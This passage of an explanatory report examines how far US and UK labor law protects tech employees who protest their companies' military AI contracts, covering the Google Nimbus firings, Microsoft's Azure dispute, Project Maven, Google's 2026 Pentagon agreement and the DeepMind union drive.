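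The Court disagreed, holding that workers keep their protection when they try to "improve their lot as employees" through channels outside their own workplace, such as a legislature. The link between a protest and the workers' interests as employees can be fairly indirect. Eastex's workers already earned more than the proposed minimum wage, but the NLRB had reasoned that the minimum affects pay well above it. The Court also said that at some point this link becomes too weak for the protest to be protected, but it did not say exactly where that point is.

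A protest over a customer is a hard case because it falls near that limit. Nimbus does not set anyone's pay or hours. Cheyne argues that a say in how one's work is used is a working condition, but earlier NLRB decisions treat attempts to change a business's general direction or product as outside the clause. The workers have a stronger case if they can show that they also sought better working conditions. In its 2024 *Home Depot* decision, about an employee who refused to remove "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) from a work apron, the NLRB held that an action qualifies as long as better working conditions are "an objective," even if other aims matter more. The employee won because the message had grown out of group complaints about racial discrimination at that store.

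The law treats how workers protest separately from what they are protesting about. In *Eastex*, the Court first asked whether the law covered the newsletter, then whether the workers could distribute it on company property. It held that they could, because they were already there rightfully and wanted to use nonworking areas in their own time, and the company had not shown that this would harm its management interests. Employees who sit in an executive's office for hours after security has told them to leave are in a very different position, and could lose their protection even if they were protesting a pay cut.

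The rules on misconduct have also moved in employers' favor. The NLRB's *Board Returns to Traditional Standards for Evaluating Employee Misconduct* announced a decision restoring tests that considered how serious the misconduct was and the setting in which it happened. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that in September 2026 the agency's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. These were apparently the same tests.

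### The charge against Google and the Microsoft memorandum

On April 29, 2024, fired workers filed a charge against Google with the NLRB, case 02-CA-341152. Claims Journal reports that it covered about 50 people whom Google had fired or put on leave, and that they wanted their jobs back. In the charge, the workers described the protest as peaceful and "directly and explicitly connected" to their working conditions. They accused Google of punishing people for taking part or appearing to take part.

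A charge is only an accusation, which staff in a regional NLRB office investigate. If they think it has merit, they issue a complaint, which leads to a hearing before a judge. NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), the agency's page for the case, listed it as open in May 2026, with the original charge but no complaint. No outcome appears to have become public since then.

A similar case at Microsoft is the best guide to how the NLRB might now decide. On July 10, 2026, lawyers in the agency's Division of Advice, which answers legal questions from regional offices, concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two employees over a protest about Gaza. The agency released their memorandum, NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), at the end of August.

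One of the two had been emailing Microsoft's leaders and posting on internal platforms about the war since 2023, and had rarely mentioned working conditions. In May 2024 employees launched No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against the company's cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Microsoft punished nobody for the campaign's petition, in which employees also called on the company to keep Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff safe by protecting pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising on company platforms.

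Later that year, two Microsoft employees invited all their colleagues to a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser on the company's campus in Redmond, Washington. Security told them to move to public land nearby because they had no permission, had advertised the event to outsiders and had an outside group as a sponsor. They went ahead with amplifiers and a large crowd. Microsoft then fired them for breaking company policy and ignoring security's instructions.

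The NLRB lawyers decided the case on the event's purpose. They wrote that it aimed to make Microsoft cut ties with Israel, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and collect money for humanitarian relief. Its only connection to a workplace demand was that the invitation linked to a campaign toolkit, which linked to the months-old petition. They concluded that this was not enough to make better working conditions "an objective" of the protest, even under *Home Depot*. They also found no sign that Microsoft's stated reasons were a pretext.

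The fired employees also argued that Microsoft's work for Israel could damage its reputation, which could hurt its finances and eventually its employees' pay and benefits. The lawyers understandably rejected this as too remote. Almost any business decision can affect a company's finances, so the argument would turn nearly every disagreement with management into a labor issue.

The memorandum is nonbinding advice from the office of the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, to a regional office, and the board members who decide cases have not ruled on the question. But the general counsel controls which charges go forward, and lawyers in her office told the regional office to dismiss this one unless the workers withdrew it.

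Decker (2026), writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor, calls the memorandum a departure from *Home Depot*. That seems slightly too strong, since the lawyers applied the decision and only noted that Carey disagrees with it. According to Labor Relations Update (2026), a blog by lawyers who represent employers, the memorandum requires a genuine workplace demand that is more than an afterthought. The blog also says the law may change further, because Carey plans to ask the board to overturn *Home Depot*.

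### What this means for the Google firings

The NLRB has not publicly applied this reasoning to Google, so any comparison is inference. The Google workers have better facts on the purpose of their protest. According to the lawsuits, two of their three demands were about employees and one of the signs in Sunnyvale was about retaliation, so the workplace grievance was apparent without following two links. Hasan Ibraheem, one of those fired, said at a news conference days later that he had wanted "to support my co-workers who have been harassed" for opposing the project.

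Google can argue that the protesters' main goal was plainly to cancel Nimbus. The Microsoft memorandum cites a federal appeals court's warning that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one." The mental health demand is open to this objection, since the protesters blamed the crisis on Nimbus. The demand about harassment is harder to dismiss, because Google could have met it while keeping the contract. That demand might be enough for legal protection under *Home Depot*, but it might not be if Carey persuades the board to overturn that decision.

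The workers' conduct is a bigger problem for them. The Microsoft organizers also ignored requests to move, but the memorandum describes no arrests and no occupation of an office. Google would probably argue that the nine who stayed until the police came had lost any protection they had. That argument is much weaker against people who left when security asked or who only handed out leaflets, so a careful decision would have to separate the 50 or so workers into groups.

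Under this law, the dispute about bystanders may matter less than whether the sit-ins were protected. If they were, firing someone mistakenly believed to have joined would probably be illegal too. If not, firing a bystander would be unfair but probably wouldn't violate the Act. Under the current general counsel, the charge seems more likely to be dismissed than to lead to a complaint, at least for the people who refused to leave.

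Google's previous dispute with the agency went better for the workers but set no precedent. In November 2019 the company fired several employees who had been active in internal protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. One of them had protested against U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which was testing a Google cloud product. Jeffrey Hirsch, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, told Fortune (2019) that Google would likely have to reinstate the workers if it had not fired other employees who did the same things.

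About a year later, the NLRB issued a complaint against Google. Axios' *U.S. labor board says Google spied on, illegally fired workers* reports that the NLRB accused the company of illegally monitoring and questioning workers who were organizing, and of firing two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, in retaliation. Google said the employees had seriously violated its policies. The headline slightly overstates the case, because the agency still has to prove the allegations in a complaint.

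It never had to prove them, because Google settled with four former engineers in March 2022, on undisclosed terms, after a judge had ordered it to hand over more than 1,500 documents that it wanted to keep confidential. According to Masmoudi, also writing on OnLabor, Spiers said that the company could still dismiss anyone it liked as long as it was prepared for a legal battle, and that there was "no real recourse." Even if a judge had decided the 2019 case, it would have been only a partial guide to the Nimbus firings, because it concerned surveillance and organizing more than the choice of a customer, and nobody had occupied an office.

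### Other legal routes

Some of the fired workers have also sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination at work. A Title VII claim doesn't raise the question of mutual aid, but it covers only the part of the protest about the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues, because objecting to a contract with Israel is not in itself opposition to discrimination at Google.

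The first of these suits is *Anderson v. Google*, a proposed class action from April 2025, in which Judge Freeman gave the account of the Sunnyvale sit-in. Google asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the workers had not protested reasonably, given its interest in a "harmonious and efficient operation." HR Dive reports that Freeman let the Title VII claims continue because the court needed more facts, but dismissed some of the state and local claims. How people protest therefore matters under Title VII as well, and Freeman has not yet decided whether the sit-ins were reasonable.

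In July 2026 another federal judge, Jesse Furman in New York, let part of a suit by a former employee, Skaf, proceed. An Arab woman who had worked at Google since 2009, she helped plan the sit-ins and joined the one in New York. Her complaint says that Google's moderators left up a colleague's post saying "Israel will prevail," apparently because it predated their guidance to avoid discussing the war. When she posted a Palestinian flag with the words "Palestine will prevail," they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. She also says that Google dropped talks about a transfer after she complained of harassment in March 2024. If she can prove this, it would support the claim that the demand about harassment was a real grievance and not a cover for the campaign against Nimbus.

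A case in Britain has a different basis. Booth (2026), in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*, reported in May that an engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had brought a legal claim over losing his job. He had handed out flyers in its London offices that read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide," urged colleagues to unionize, and emailed them about Google's 2025 decision to drop its promise not to pursue AI weapons.

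The engineer argues that Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that his emails and flyers were a form of whistleblowing. Neither argument requires him to show that he was trying to improve anyone's working conditions, which is the main obstacle in the American cases. Unlike the Americans, though, he has to contend with Google's claim that he resigned. He denies it, and Google DeepMind says his account "does not accurately reflect the facts."

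Google employees sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over its military work, criticized Google publicly despite the agreement. In early November, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The promise does not cover current employees.

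## How much influence workers have had over military AI contracts

Employee protests can attract publicity and recruits, and even lead a company to rewrite its internal rules, without affecting any contract. Workers have influenced a contract only if the company changed what it does for a customer and probably would not have done so without them. Google's employees did this in 2018 over Project Maven. Microsoft's employees probably share the credit with reporters for the company's partial withdrawal in 2025. Nimbus has continued, and in April 2026 Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon despite a letter of protest from hundreds of its staff.

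### Project Maven

Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Many Google employees learned of their company's part in it from news reports in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and several resigned. They wanted Google to cancel the work and promise never to "build warfare technology." In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

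There is good evidence that the protest caused the decision. Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, then the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google also had a financial reason to continue the work. The contract was worth only a few million dollars at first, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept showed that Google expected it to grow to about $250 million a year.

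The workers' success had limits. Google let the contract run out instead of canceling it, and Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military, took over, so the petition changed Google's conduct without limiting what the Pentagon could do. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of its new principles, but by December 2022 it had won a share of a $9 billion replacement. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance after less than seven years.

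### Nimbus

NOTA has not had this kind of influence. Google and Amazon still supply the Israeli government, and neither is known to have withdrawn any service from an Israeli agency because of the campaign.

The campaign can more plausibly claim to have turned a little-known purchasing deal into a public controversy and brought other people into the movement. It helped launch No Azure for Apartheid, the Microsoft campaign that began a month after Google's mass firings, although Microsoft employees had been raising the war with their managers since 2023 and might have organized anyway. Concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology was also one of the main reasons for the union drive at Google DeepMind.

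### Microsoft's partial withdrawal

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 because he thought it was "one of the lesser evil big tech companies," he told In These Times for *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. He later learned that the Israeli military was using Azure, the cloud service he worked on, and helped start No Azure for Apartheid. Microsoft fired him in October 2024 after a campus vigil. Lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board later decided that the law did not protect the vigil.

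The campaign continued, and it interrupted several company events in the spring of 2025. That May, Microsoft said it had conducted reviews in response to concerns from employees and the public, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After a year of protest, Microsoft had not changed the service it provided.

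On August 6, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later. Protesters then set up an encampment on its campus and, on August 26, occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. On September 25, Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, and that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

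The reporting seems to have been the immediate cause, since the second review began before the encampment and the office sit-in. Smith's explanation supports this, though a company has an obvious reason not to credit people it has just fired or had arrested. The reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so employees who leaked may have mattered more than those who protested. The protests probably made the findings harder to ignore. The result fell well short of the campaign's demand, because Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military.

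### Google's classified Pentagon agreement

On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified military work. About a third of the signers stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents. Google confirmed the next day that it had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The agreement also lets the Pentagon ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings.

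The agreement states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web describes this wording as advisory. Google also can't see what users do on a network cut off from the internet, so it would have trouble noticing a breach. The signers had anticipated this and argued that Google could guarantee it stayed out of such uses only by refusing all classified work.

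A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026) for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures. Google did not change course and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the U.S. military.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried a quieter approach. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. It went no further. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign a deal like the one it later made with the Pentagon, and Turner resigned after it did. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, published in Transformer, Turner argues that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the agreement but probably never threatened to leave over it. Turner is guessing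 about private conversations, but one irreplaceable executive plausibly has more influence than hundreds of signatures.

Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been advancing. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records reviewed by Bloomberg. The withdrawal came more than two months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Employees who staffed or informed the review may have had some influence, but no public evidence shows how much.

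### Why the outcomes differed

In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), one DeepMind researcher said that workers' leverage had never been "very direct" and came from pointing out a problem and making a controversial project too damaging for the company to continue. On this account, a company should give way when the protest harms it more than leaving the contract would.

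| Case | What was at stake | Ease of leaving | Rivals | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | A few million dollars, with hopes of much more | Google could let it expire | Palantir took over | Press reports revealed Google's role | Google did not renew |
| Nimbus, 2021 onward | $1.2 billion across two suppliers | Reported penalties for cutting off service | Amazon could absorb Google's share | Leaked terms, but little about specific uses of Google's tools | Contract continues |
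| Microsoft, 2025 | Some services within a larger relationship | Microsoft could enforce its own rules | Israel reportedly planned a move to Amazon | Detailed reporting on one surveillance system | Microsoft cut some services to one unit |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Google's wider business with the U.S. military | Refusal risked government retaliation | Most major competitors had accepted similar terms | Contract wording, but no view of classified uses | Google went ahead |

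A contract's price matters less than it might seem to. Google gave up Maven, which was small, even though it expected the contract to become large. Microsoft could meet some of its critics' demands and still keep Israel as a customer, whereas Google and Amazon are reportedly not allowed to cut off any Israeli government body from Nimbus.

Israel wrote the Nimbus terms partly with employee pressure in mind, which suggests that customers have also learned from earlier protests. A worker victory like the one over Project Maven can therefore make the next contract harder for a company to leave.

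Google's management also seems to have learned from Maven. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over the project, told Fortune that the company afterward closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. In 2026, according to the DeepMind researcher, some staff did not know the Pentagon letter existed because Google had never clearly announced the deal. Nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees supported the 2018 petition. The thousand signatures in 2026 represented closer to half a percent of a workforce that had more than doubled.

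The job market has also changed. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for much of the workers' lost influence, and said that companies want to shift money into AI that they think may even replace engineers. A threat to resign is weaker when the employer is already trying to shrink its staff. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports on a petition that workers delivered in July, with more than four times as many signatures as the Pentagon letter. Google's employees still sign petitions, but job security seems to motivate more of them than military contracts do.

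Rivals' conduct probably made the biggest difference to Google's Pentagon decision. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Google had mainly risked losing a contract and some goodwill in Washington in 2018, but by 2026 its executives could point to a competitor that the government had punished for refusing.

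OpenAI's experience suggests that pressure can still affect the terms of a contract. Its own Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some kinds of domestic surveillance. But it's hard to separate the employees' effect from that of customers, who can cost a company money directly.

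### The case for taking military work

Executives have defended these contracts on principle as well as for the money. The New York Times reported that during the Maven dispute, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff it was better for peace if militaries worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defense contractors. In 2019, when Microsoft employees objected to a contract for army headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

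Google justified dropping its weapons pledge in 2025 by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership," and argued that democracies should lead AI development. On this view, if Google's engineers refuse to help, the military will use worse tools or fall behind countries with fewer scruples. The drone contest suggests that Google also distinguishes between selling a general-purpose model and building a weapon, although that distinction matters less when Google can't see how the customer uses the model.

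Some employees agree with the executives. A 2019 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the American AI professionals it polled were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, especially humanitarian ones. The survey predates the war in Gaza and the current contracts, so its findings are dated. The great majority of Google's staff did not sign the 2026 letter, but this is weak evidence of their views, since many had not heard of it and others feared the consequences.

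The democratic argument is strongest when employees are citizens of the country whose military they would help, because they can vote for a different policy. It is weaker for Nimbus, since most Google and Amazon employees can't vote in Israel. Governments also routinely buy products with conditions attached, so an employee can support national defense and still think a contract needs enforceable limits.

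### Liguori's resignation and the DeepMind union

Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She first learned about Nimbus while on maternity leave during the war. After returning in August 2025, she asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels. She told Breese that Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on "aggressive language."

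The Pentagon agreement finally led Liguori to quit. She stopped working the day after Google announced it, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries, whereas many other AI researchers had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. In her resignation letter, she also called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea."

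Her departure did not change either contract, but she also publicized the lifetime non-disparagement clause. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports researchers' objections that the clause could stop people from warning about AI risks. Within about two weeks of her resignation, Google promised not to enforce it against former UK staff.

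Given the timing, Liguori and her colleagues probably brought this about, though Google could say it was only spelling out its existing practice. Google has also changed its contracts for new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers still want it to amend the old ones. Google gave up far less than it would have by dropping a customer, but the concession may still matter in later disputes because former employees are among the few people who can describe military work from the inside.

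Liguori had also supported the union drive at DeepMind's London office. In early May 2026, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at the lab backed a bid for recognition alongside another union, Unite. The union members want Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Later that month, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

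By December 1, a ballot covering about 1,200 employees was approaching. Steinhorn (2026) argues in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that these workers can still influence the company because AI researchers are scarce, DeepMind worries about losing them, and it hasn't had layoffs in years. Some employees want to organize before automation makes them easier to replace. Steinhorn writes for a newsletter sympathetic to the union and relies mainly on evidence from union supporters. Still, DeepMind's researchers are in a different position from the many Google employees who fear for their jobs. But senior DeepMind researchers had signed the Pentagon letter, and it made no difference.

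Winning the ballot would not give the union a say over contracts. Google argues that it would have to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* supports much of that position, since the legal right covers "pay, hours and holidays." The union could bargain about ethics only if Google agreed, willingly or under pressure. A right to refuse particular projects seems a more realistic goal than a veto over customers, because it concerns what an employee has to do at work.

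Redwine and Tan (2026), in *The Perils of Delayed Conflict*, doubt that recognition should come first. Drawing on their experience organizing in technology companies, they argue that a long campaign for legal status delays the disputes that would teach workers to act together. They still consider recognition useful when it adds to workers' leverage. They mainly criticize American labor law, but their concern also applies to DeepMind, where by December the drive had been public for seven months and the Pentagon agreement was already in force.

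The CWU has raised the possibility of "research strikes," in which employees would stop work on products such as Gemini. Because Google's models need constant work, a strike would put pressure on the company in a way that a petition can't. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes," but she did not claim that one was close.
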